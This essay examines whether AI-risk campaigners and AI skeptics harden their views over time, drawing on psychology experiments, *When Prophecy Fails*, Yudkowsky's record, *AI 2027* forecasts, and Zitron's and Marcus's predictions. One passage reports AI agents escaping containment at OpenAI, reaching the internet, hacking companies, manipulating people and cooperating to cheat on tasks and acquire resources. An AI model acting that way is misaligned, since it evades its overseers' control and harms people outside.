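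The experiment also bears on audience capture. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was most liberal, people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position averaged 5.5 if they expected to meet a liberal, 4.4 if they expected a conservative, and 4.8 if they expected nobody. Much of the shift went along with a change in the thoughts they had written down, so they were not simply flattering the listener. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they had tried to see the issue as the listener would. People who had to state a position straight away showed no reliable shift.

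Tetlock and Kim measured accuracy in an earlier experiment, *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987). They showed participants a stranger's answers to 16 items on a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the answers to 16 more. Participants who learned before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and had more appropriate confidence, than those who learned this after seeing them or who answered anonymously.

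If the results carry over, we would expect a commentator to think most carefully while preparing her first article for readers she does not know. Once it is published, every invitation to discuss it gives her a reason to look for arguments that she was right. But few commentators start out writing for strangers, and many already know what their readers think. In the 1989 experiment, people who knew their listener's views shifted toward those views and were less self-critical.

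### *When Prophecy Fails*

Dorothy Martin, a housewife living near Chicago, believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, who developed dissonance theory, joined the group with Henry Riecken, Stanley Schachter and several paid observers, all posing as believers. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on December 21, Martin reported a new message saying the flood had been called off because her group had spread so much light, and the believers telephoned the press.

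*When Prophecy Fails* reports that a group which had shunned publicity began seeking converts after its prophecy failed, because winning other people over would help to quiet its own doubts. The book limits this prediction to believers who hold the belief deeply, have done something for it that is hard to undo, and have the support of other believers. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute, and the believers must recognise that events have refuted it.

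Many forecasts about AI do not meet the requirement to be specific. The events of a single year cannot refute the view that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, or the view that current methods will eventually stall. People who hold such views may therefore never face the kind of failure the book describes.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims are false. The group had sought converts for months before December. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief supporter, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers about the prophecy. According to the book, nobody printed his letter, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a UFO magazine. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

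The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a visiting cemetery-plot salesman. On December 18, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for about an hour and a half. The book treats the first conversation as part of a quiet period and the second as energetic recruiting.

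The material most damaging to the book concerns the night the saucers failed to arrive. The group revered Riecken, one of the researchers, as "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual role. That night he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a speech about everything he had given up, saying "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. The book's best evidence of persistent belief therefore came from people a researcher had just prompted to express it.

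Kelly found that the new message kept the group going for several days at most, and it soon broke up. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of Martin's teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead.

Kelly counts Martin's remark as a recantation. It looks more like a defence of her belief system, since she gave up the failed prediction by reinterpreting it and went on believing in alien messages. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, raises a related objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment and should have paid more attention to how the leaders' commitment to UFO belief deepened. Kelly replies in his paper that general belief in UFOs does not count,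 because Festinger's team treated only the specific prophecy as refuted. He is right about the book's claim, but for a study of commentators it matters that someone can drop a predicted date and keep the worldview that produced it.

Other failed prophecies support Kelly's view of recruitment. In the studies he cites of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, failure did not increase recruiting and often reduced recruiting or enthusiasm. Earlier reviewers had concluded that most groups survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly argues that they relied too much on surviving groups, which are easier to find than dissolved ones. A study of only the people still active in the AI debate would have the same problem, because commentators who lost confidence may have stopped writing.

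Dissonance theory rests on many later experiments, so Kelly's findings do not refute it. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026, reposted from Psychology Today), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out that nobody claimed belief always grows after a failure or stays strong forever. They cite a 1975 study in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed in his divinity more strongly. This evidence is more controlled than that from the saucer group, but the researcher could not choose who would accept the article, so some other difference between those readers and the rest may explain the result.

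A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Festinger's team fits the theory better than Martin's group does, since the researchers saw their own prediction fail and then spread it more widely. But Kelly accuses the researchers of knowing that their account was false. If he is right, they were promoting a claim they didn't believe, and the episode is not evidence about self-persuasion.

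Writers can still cite *When Prophecy Fails* as the origin of a hypothesis and its conditions. With Kelly's corrections, they can also cite it as a case in which a few believers, encouraged by observers they trusted, maintained a reinterpretation for some days. They should not cite it as evidence that a failed prediction makes people believe more firmly or campaign harder.

### Psychologists who changed their minds

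Psychologists provide the best evidence that experts can revise their beliefs. In the 2010s, large teams repeated well-known experiments to check the results. Three of these projects together confirmed 55% of 51 prominent findings, which gave many psychologists reason to doubt something they had believed.

*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists. They read summaries of original findings, estimated the size of each effect and gave the probability that it was more than trivial. Some also predicted how different replication results would change their confidence. A year to a year and a half later, they read the actual results and answered again.

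The psychologists revised their beliefs substantially in the direction of the new evidence, and by about as much as they had predicted. They still moved less than Bayesian updating from their own starting beliefs would require. McDiarmid regards this shortfall as an obstacle to science correcting itself. UC Merced (2021), where one of his co-authors works, was more hopeful, concluding that behavioural scientists may be less prone to motivated reasoning than people have feared.

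Psychologists with more at stake in a finding did not revise their beliefs detectably less than others did. There was also no sign that participants were more critical of a repeat experiment when criticism would have protected their earlier belief. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility revised their beliefs slightly more.

Psychologists also raised their confidence too little after a success, just as they lowered it too little after a failure. Someone defending a favourite theory would probably welcome good news and resist only the bad, so this pattern looks more like ordinary stubbornness. Some of the shortfall may even have been reasonable because, as McDiarmid notes, a psychologist who already knows other evidence about an effect should change their confidence less than someone who has read only the original study.

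AI commentators rarely have such favourable conditions for changing their minds. The psychologists received a clear numerical result from a large experiment, and some had already written down how they would respond to it. Most were probably judging other people's work in a survey, where changing their minds would have no public consequences. A psychologist can be personally invested in a finding without ever having defended it publicly, so finding no effect here does not rule out an effect of public commitment.

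## Have pause campaigners and high-p(doom) commentators hardened?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's public position became more extreme between 2007 and 2025, and he has rejected the suggestion that chatbots disproved part of his early case. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill almost everyone, have moved later and then earlier again as evidence arrived. We can't tell from either record whether arguing in public changed what Yudkowsky or the forecasters believe, because nobody measured their private estimates along the way.

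### A warning from inside the movement

People worried about AI were discussing self-persuasion years before any of them organised a protest. In *Cached Selves* (2009), Salamon and Rayhawk warned readers of the forum LessWrong that a casual remark can change what the speaker believes long afterwards. They thought people infer their beliefs partly from what they remember saying, unless they also remember someone pressing them to say it. A woman who praises a friend's poem out of politeness may later think she liked it. Salamon and Rayhawk expected that anyone in their own cause who talked to potential donors and recruits would similarly drift toward believing what those people wanted to hear.

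Their most striking evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Freedman and Fraser. When a volunteer asked homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards, 19% agreed. Among homeowners who had accepted a three-inch version two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Even among those who had only signed a petition to keep America beautiful, nearly half later agreed to the large sign. But the experiment measured what people would do for a cause that almost everyone supports, so it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

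In 2021 one of the two authors added that a large majority of studies on priming, the influence of incidental words or sights on later behaviour, had probably failed when other researchers repeated them. The author had not looked into this in depth, and still used many of the essay's remedies because they seemed to help.

The sign experiment concerns commitment, not priming. The 39-laboratory experiment on tuition fees is a better guide to commitment. Arguing for higher fees slightly raised students' support for them, as Salamon and Rayhawk would have expected. But being free to refuse made no difference to this effect, which counts against the idea that people discount what they say under pressure.

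The essay lists fifteen possible remedies without recommending any of them. The experiments on commitment and debating support some better than others.

| Remedy | How well it fits the experiments |
|---|---|
| Speak anonymously | Well. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, taking a position made people's thinking more one-sided only if they expected to discuss it with someone. |
| Avoid definite claims that would be embarrassing to retract | Fairly well. Students who had written down an estimate of the peas made less use of a helpful hint. |
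| Say only what the evidence best supports | Poorly. In some experiments, students who repeated their sincere opinions became more extreme. |
| Treat anything said for a small reward as if said at gunpoint | Poorly. Freedom to refuse made no difference in the tuition experiment, although the researchers varied choice and not pay. |
| Write critiques of your own view | Unclear. Debaters could list more opposing arguments after a debate, but the gap between the sides remained. |

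Campaigners can hardly use the two best-supported remedies, because a campaign needs named speakers who make short, definite demands. Salamon and Rayhawk guessed that LessWrong readers might be less susceptible than average, and suggested testing this. The comparison with debating tournaments is discouraging, because people in the debating community knew about the bias and had it anyway.

### A campaigner's answer

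Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks the fear of becoming a "soldier" is wildly overblown. In the writer Julia Galef's metaphor, a soldier defends a position, while a scout tries to see what is there. Elmore has described people who were afraid of becoming soldiers. They believed the AI industry would destroy the world but shook with fear at joining a protest, in case someone photographed them beside an "unnuanced" sign. Many were effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

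Elmore replied that a scout's map is worthless unless somebody acts on it. She wrote that she was a scout when she designed her campaigns, and that she is an officer when she plans a protest and a soldier when she attends one. She said that her judgement had survived and that she felt her picture of the world had become more accurate. She added that many useful actions don't require a very accurate picture.

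Most objections in the comments raised other issues. One commenter argued that a pause might backfire, for example by letting China get ahead or by polarising the debate too early, and that Elmore's critics might have done their own scouting and reached a different answer. Another complained that she was arguing from the wording of a metaphor. A commenter from the animal protection movement took her side, saying some of the most resolute soldiers they knew were also the scouts they most admired.

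Elmore's confidence in her own judgement is very weak evidence that it has improved, because a campaigner who had persuaded herself would also feel that she saw things more accurately. The debaters who shifted toward their assigned side, for example, probably believed what they reported.

Elmore used to be more cautious about mixing the two roles. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore (2022) wondered whether political campaigners should withdraw from effective altruists' discussions about their own movement. In February 2024 she described a mistake that is the closest thing in this debate to a direct report of self-persuasion. In her press release for a protest she had organised at OpenAI, she wrongly said that the company had changed its charter, when it had only changed its usage policy. She wrote that after hearing herself repeat the error, she had "kind of convinced" herself that OpenAI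 had crossed a much more serious line.

When she discovered the mistake, she spent hours correcting it wherever it had appeared and told the other protesters. The protest went ahead. Mikhail Samin, who took part, objected that even the corrected wording was misleading, because OpenAI's work with the Pentagon was on cybersecurity tools and preventing veteran suicide. Elmore disagreed.

The episode shows that a campaigner can persuade herself with a slip of the tongue, and that she can notice and say so. But anyone could check this error by comparing two documents, whereas a campaigner has no such way to check whether she has become too sure that AI will cause a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote in the same thread in 2025 that peer pressure and incentives affect even people who think they are unaffected. He was writing about the influence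 of the AI companies, but peer pressure can affect campaigners too.

Elmore may still be right about the size of the danger. The average debater moved only three or four points on questions of fact, so the experiments give no reason to fear that one afternoon of protesting will ruin someone's judgement. But they provide little evidence about the effect of leading a campaign for several years.

Campaigners are also sometimes less sure than their slogans sound. In 2023, jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles wondered how anyone becomes confident enough for the energy that activism seems to need. At a protest both had attended, his sign had read "Careful Now". Elmore mentioned a fellow organiser who was unsure that a pause would be good but more confident that advocating one was.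 If that organiser is now certain that a pause would be good, a record of his doubts from 2023 would be useful evidence that he had persuaded himself, though events might have convinced him instead.

### Yudkowsky's position since 2007

Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence, but he has warned about it under his own name for about two decades. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device that grants wishes literally. If someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, the device may throw her out of it. A safe wish would need a great deal of information, because it would have to include everything the son cares about, such as his mother's health. The researcher Matthew Barnett collected quotations, including several of Yudkowsky's later statements, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*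 (Barnett, 2023).

| Year | Where | What Yudkowsky stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The essay *Magical Categories* | Examples of good outcomes will not by themselves give an AI the goal that its makers had in mind. |
| 2010 | An online comment | He praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. |
| 2016 | A talk | Alignment, or making an AI pursue what people intend, is hard. He told a fable about programmers who give an AI a flawed goal. |
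| 2022 | An essay on "AGI ruin" | With existing techniques, humanity is not on course to build even an AI that reliably refrains from killing everyone. |
| 2025 | His book with Nate Soares | If anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. |

Yudkowsky's central warning in these texts is fairly constant: people will find it very hard to give a powerful AI the right goals, and they may not survive a failure. His view of what to do about it has changed much more. A commenter in Elmore's thread recalled in 2025 that MIRI's early thinking included building a safe "seed" AI. By 2025, Yudkowsky wanted everyone to stop building powerful AI. According to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 article in The New York Times, he told the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

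His public policy position has therefore become more extreme. It is harder to tell whether he has become more confident, because none of the earlier texts in the table gives a figure to compare with the 99.5%. He has certainly become more committed. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions and other help, so a retraction would now embarrass many people besides the authors. Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible*, found the book more up to date than the authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent.

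Selection explains much of this record. Yudkowsky took up the subject long before it was fashionable, and people who found the danger unconvincing rarely spent two decades writing about it. But selection can't explain why he went from wanting to build a safe AI to wanting nobody to build one. He could reasonably attribute that change to evidence, since AI became capable much faster than anyone learned to control it. Years of making the case could have had the same effect, and his career alone can't show how much each contributed.

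### Did chatbots disprove an early warning?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, critics could check one of Yudkowsky's arguments against a real system. Barnett divided the problem of giving an AI good goals into two tasks. The first is to produce a usable description of what people value, accurate enough to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to make the AI pursue what is described. Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had called both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier. GPT-4 gave sensible answers about which outcomes were good, and it usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said.

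He wanted MIRI to admit that one part of the problem had turned out easier than expected, and to become somewhat more optimistic. He never accused MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he didn't think GPT-4 cared about those values.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that the hard part had always been making an AI care. In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that his parable concerned how much information has to get into a machine's preferences, perhaps "13,333 bits or whatever". He said that if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict how people would want the grandmother rescued, he would have said yes, obviously. He asked whether he was "making up post-hoc excuses" and argued that he was not, because predicting people's answers requires only knowledge. He also added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* protesting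 that people were misrepresenting it.

Both sides can quote old texts in their favour, sometimes the same one. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. This distinction, which is Yudkowsky's, was in print six years before GPT-4, so he did not invent it to explain chatbots away. But two other statements from 2017 fit Barnett's reading better. In the same passage, MIRI called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read. In a talk that year, Soares compared a misaligned AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's instructions left out most of what he cared about. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

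Rob Bensinger of MIRI, one of the three people Barnett was addressing, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science. He called this an update to some of their models. The remark that Yudkowsky praised in 2010 also looks wrong now, since GPT-4 understood English sentences and was nowhere near controlling Earth's destiny. Barnett suspects that the two mistakes are connected. If AI learned to understand language only just before it became dangerous, that understanding would have come too late to help anyone align it.

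Even a fair revision might have been too small for outsiders to see. Suppose a pessimist was 90% sure that alignment is extremely hard. She thought an obliging chatbot had a 40% chance of appearing before dangerous AI if she was right, and an 80% chance if she was wrong. Once it appeared, her confidence should have fallen to

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.82

or 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could take the chatbots seriously and still sound almost exactly as worried as before.

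The argument went badly partly because of how people conducted it. One LessWrong reviewer thought much of the early response attacked Barnett for claims he had not made, and found it implausible that the 2007 essay was not a parable about AI. The same reviewer suspected that middle-aged people, the reviewer included, easily forget having changed their minds. Another reviewer blamed Barnett's confrontational tone. A year later Barnett had not changed his mind either, though he regretted his careless wording.

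By 2025 Barnett also had commitments of his own. He runs Mechanize, an AI company, with Erdil and Besiroglu. Their November essay for the company, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), accused the pessimists of telling untestable stories. The charge is too strong if it means that nothing could count against Yudkowsky's view. Barnett himself had proposed two observations that might, in a 2024 reply to Yudkowsky. One was an AI that matched very capable people on tasks lasting months, followed instructions as intended and let its operators shut it down. The other was shops selling strawberries made with advanced nanotechnology that AI had helped develop, with everyone still alive.

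The main warning still held after GPT-4 because it never depended on AI misunderstanding people. A supporting argument did become weaker, and MIRI's side admitted this about the timing of language ability but hardly about the difficulty of describing human values. Good evidence explains why they kept the main warning better than hardening does. Their reluctance to concede the smaller point about values looks more like defending a belief system, though Yudkowsky could equally have been tired of answering cruder critics who really had misread him.

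### A disappointing year and an alarming one

In the summer of 2025, many advocates were becoming more pessimistic. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a 2025 article, described how chatbots' strange behaviour could look to them like early signs that the technology was getting out of control. One chatbot, xAI's Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Then in August OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong."

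Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish was thankful for the extra time. The delay did not make them doubt the danger. The Berkeley professor Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence", and Toner thought AGI would be an enormous problem even if it were 30 years away.

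This resembles the "right but early" defence, but it came with a real concession about dates. It is also sound, because a slow year is much better evidence about when AGI will arrive than about whether it will be safe. The interviews can't show how advocates in general reacted, because a journalist looking for the movement's biggest names will mostly find people who are still in it. Some of the resolve probably comes from this selection.

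On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet. They wrote that the agents began hacking other companies in July, that agents manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic, and that groups of agents had cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. None of these systems was superhuman in the book's sense, so the incidents neither fulfil nor refute its main prediction. They do bear on Barnett's dispute with Yudkowsky, since an agent can understand what its makers want and still do something else.

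In November, the evaluation group METR reported that AI research at Anthropic was accelerating, and many people reconsidered how much time was left. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long been less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, said AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would kill or enslave people or otherwise make normal life impossible within a year.

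Advocates moved their dates in response to both GPT-5 and the METR report, though they called the first a distraction and treated the second as a turning point. That difference could be a sign of hardening, but a disappointing product is also weaker evidence than measurements from inside a leading company. If only longtime campaigners had become more alarmed in November, self-persuasion would be a plausible explanation. But Christiano and Patel also became more alarmed, and they had not spent years telling the public that everyone would die. Their reaction is better evidence that the news itself was alarming, though it is not independent confirmation, because these people read and interview one another.

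Alarm about timing doesn't always come with despair, either. Eight days after announcing that there was no time, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks in *AI #196* "that we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". A holiday message is weak evidence of a writer's p(doom), but a commentator who was simply becoming more extreme would have had little reason to write it.

### The *AI 2027* forecasts

The best evidence against hardening comes from *AI 2027* and a later forecast by Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it. *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, and its title gave a date for superhuman AI, which would make a later date awkward to admit. Around the turn of 2026, however, Kokotajlo gave even odds that an "automated coder" would arrive by late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He therefore expected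 even this milestone well after 2027.

News articles made much of the change. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their estimates had shifted gradually and that people had misunderstood them. They set out how their estimates had moved over time, so readers could check the correction. This matters because correcting the press can be another way to avoid admitting an error.

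The forecasts then moved back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group had switched to a newer version of METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, added results from three recent models and concluded that this length was doubling faster. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again, and the forecasters said that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

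By November, according to Wennerberg, the group expected an AI that could match the staff of an AI lab to arrive sometime in 2027. This was close to the scenario's original forecast, but Kokotajlo had moved years away from that date before moving back. Comparing only the first and last forecasts would hide that change.

Good evidence explains this record better than hardening or selection. People who had talked themselves into a date would have little reason to postpone it in public, and the forecasters tied their revisions to measurements that others could examine. Lifland also revisited the scenario in an August interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), which covered the choice of 2027 and his current views on the pace of AI progress.

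The forecasters' flexibility about dates doesn't show that they are equally flexible about danger. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that when Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors, on November 27, they agreed about more than their host had expected. Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that, before 2029, AI would rapidly become more competent than any human expert, while Erdil gave about 20%. If this happens, it will favour Kokotajlo's estimate by at least 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1.

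Neither result would settle their other crux, which was how well such AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. The passage of time won't test this as clearly as it will test the predicted dates, so a forecaster could keep revising the year of superintelligence without ever having to reconsider whether it would be a catastrophe.

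## Have prominent AI skeptics hardened?

Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited AI skeptics, has repeatedly been wrong about AI and has conceded little. Gary Marcus has a better record and has agreed in writing to tests that could prove him wrong, although he now gives AI less credit on those tests than it seems to deserve. Both men's mistakes are mostly about what AI can do or what it is worth. Skeptics of AI risk have made far fewer claims that anyone can check yet.

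### Ed Zitron's predictions

Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. He is a capability skeptic who also thinks AI is a financial bubble, a case he first made in March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*.

In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu compared Zitron's predictions with what had happened, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* He chose Zitron because Zitron was the AI skeptic he saw cited most often. Luu analyzed one talk from November 2024 to see how Zitron reasons, then checked a longer list of predictions. The first two rows of the table come from that talk. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes Luu on the other two.

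| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company". | Its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. |
| Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow. | Over the same two years, revenue rose from $307 billion to $403 billion at Google's parent company and from $228 billion to $305 billion at Microsoft. |
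| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, will sell at a fire-sale price. Even $10 billion is not plausible. | It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. |
| The AI bubble will burst by the second quarter of 2026 at the latest. | AI shares did not fall sharply until the autumn. |

Luu also checked how Zitron had reached his conclusions, because a conclusion can be right or wrong whether or not the reasoning behind it is good. For Meta, Zitron cited an apparent drop in Facebook's monthly users, which he seems to have taken from an outside firm's estimates. Meta's own figures showed no lasting drop. Zitron also blamed one executive for ruining Google's search engine. Luu doubted this and pointed out that, even if it were true, Google could have kept growing through YouTube and its cloud business.

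Luu disclosed that he owns AI shares, mainly through index funds, that he used to work at Google, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. He said he had never been strongly for or against the idea of rapid AI progress, though in 2015 he had written that people were underestimating AI's ability to replace workers. This background doesn't change Meta's revenue figures, but it could have influenced which of Zitron's many statements he chose to list.

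The choice of Zitron matters more because, given Tetlock's results on famous experts, the most widely cited skeptic is probably a poor guide to skeptics in general. Luu had earlier reviewed the other side too, using Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong.

### What Zitron has conceded

Zitron has said little in public about these wrong predictions. Heer (2026) reports in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that when a Vanity Fair interviewer asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years. Heer was unimpressed, because Luu had found wrong predictions from as late as November 2025.

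Luu noticed that most of Zitron's later predictions were either untestable or not yet due. Some of this is unavoidable, since many of a forecaster's 2026 predictions would still be open in an audit done that September. The untestable predictions are a stronger sign that Zitron moved to safer claims, though a reader would need to know whether he made fewer of them before.

The best evidence that Zitron has hardened, meaning that he responds less to contrary evidence, comes from his claims about the present. In December 2024 he claimed that generative AI products had been stuck for over a year. In January 2026 he claimed that the models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that together these claims imply AI had not improved since December 2023. In mid-2026 Zitron admitted to limited improvement, but that June he also published a newsletter called *AI Is Slowing Down*.

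It is less clear that Zitron has become more extreme, since he was already calling AI a bubble in 2024. We also can't tell what he privately believes. Luu thinks the false statements appeal to Zitron's audience, and Zitron does sell subscriptions. That would be consistent with audience capture, but also with Zitron saying what he has always thought.

His financial argument may still be right. Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated it in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* for the Carnegie Endowment, which called his work on AI finances essential reading even for his critics. A commenter quoted by Tsai defends three parts of it, all of which could be true even if the models have improved: OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to earn enough to meet their commitments, managers push AI on their staff without understanding it, and too many data centres could cause an economic crisis.

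If the autumn's fall in share prices continues, Zitron could reasonably say that he was right about the bubble but early. He would still have missed his own deadline, and the fall wouldn't make what he said about Cursor or the models correct. By October, when he published *AI Had Better Work Out*, he was promoting his premium newsletter as a weekly guide to the finances of the AI bubble.

### Gary Marcus keeps score

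Marcus publishes dated predictions and grades them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he judged nearly all of his seven main predictions for 2024 correct. For example, companies were fighting a price war, and OpenAI had not released a model it thought worthy of the name GPT-5. He allowed one possible exception, OpenAI's o3, which had been announced but not yet released. A year later Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

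That is a good score, but several of the predictions were that little would change. Marcus expected modest profits or none from AI models, and very little regulation in the United States. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and one who thinks it will never arrive would both have agreed with those predictions, so the score does little to show which of them is right.

These predictions did distinguish Marcus from the boldest optimists. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside reviewer marked Musk's forecast mostly false and Taelin's false.

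The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked his predictions for longer. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, he concluded that they had held up well but that he had been slightly too optimistic, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic. Brooks also grades his own predictions, but anyone can check his grading against the original dates.

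### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's best test is a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

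| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film | Follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| Read a new novel | Reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Match those in The New York Times, with no obvious fabrications |
| Play almost any new video game | Learn the basics within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
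| Write legal briefs | Be persuasive and invent no cases |
| Write software | Reliably produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| Write books | Reach Pulitzer level in fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help |
| Write screenplays | Reach Oscar level, with little or no human help |
| Make scientific discoveries | Reach Nobel level, with little or no human help |
| Translate published proofs into a form that software can check | Succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics |

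At these odds, Brundage should have wanted AI's chance of success to be at least

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 0.91

or 91%. Marcus would have had reason to accept even if he had thought AI had a 90% chance, so the bet reveals almost nothing about how confident he was. He and Brundage warned readers about this themselves. They also promised to donate the money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

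The bet is useful because both men agreed beforehand on what the result would mean. They wrote that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They didn't appoint judges at the time but agreed to choose a panel together. They also narrowed the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. This made the task easier for AI, so Marcus had agreed to a change that favored his opponent.

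Marcus would still win if AI did seven of the ten tasks, failing only to write great books, write great screenplays and make great discoveries unaided. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus seem to have reasoned similarly. In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 of them together gave Marcus an 83% chance. Related forecasts gave AI a 99% chance of handling the novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of translating proofs.

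### "Approximately zero"

Marcus has also tried to bet with Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged his remarks about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. When Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet $1 million. An investor then raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

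On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) accused Musk of quietly moving the date back by two years and criticised journalists for letting him do it. Marcus wrote that Musk had answered neither his latest $1 million offer nor the earlier one. The offers are weak evidence of Marcus's confidence because they cost him nothing unless Musk accepts, but they commit him to a definite claim, which Musk's critics usually don't make.

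In the same post, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten Brundage tasks. He had said much the same at the end of 2025, when he thought no system had solved more than four and perhaps none had solved any. But AI had improved a great deal by September 2026, which made a similar judgement much harsher.

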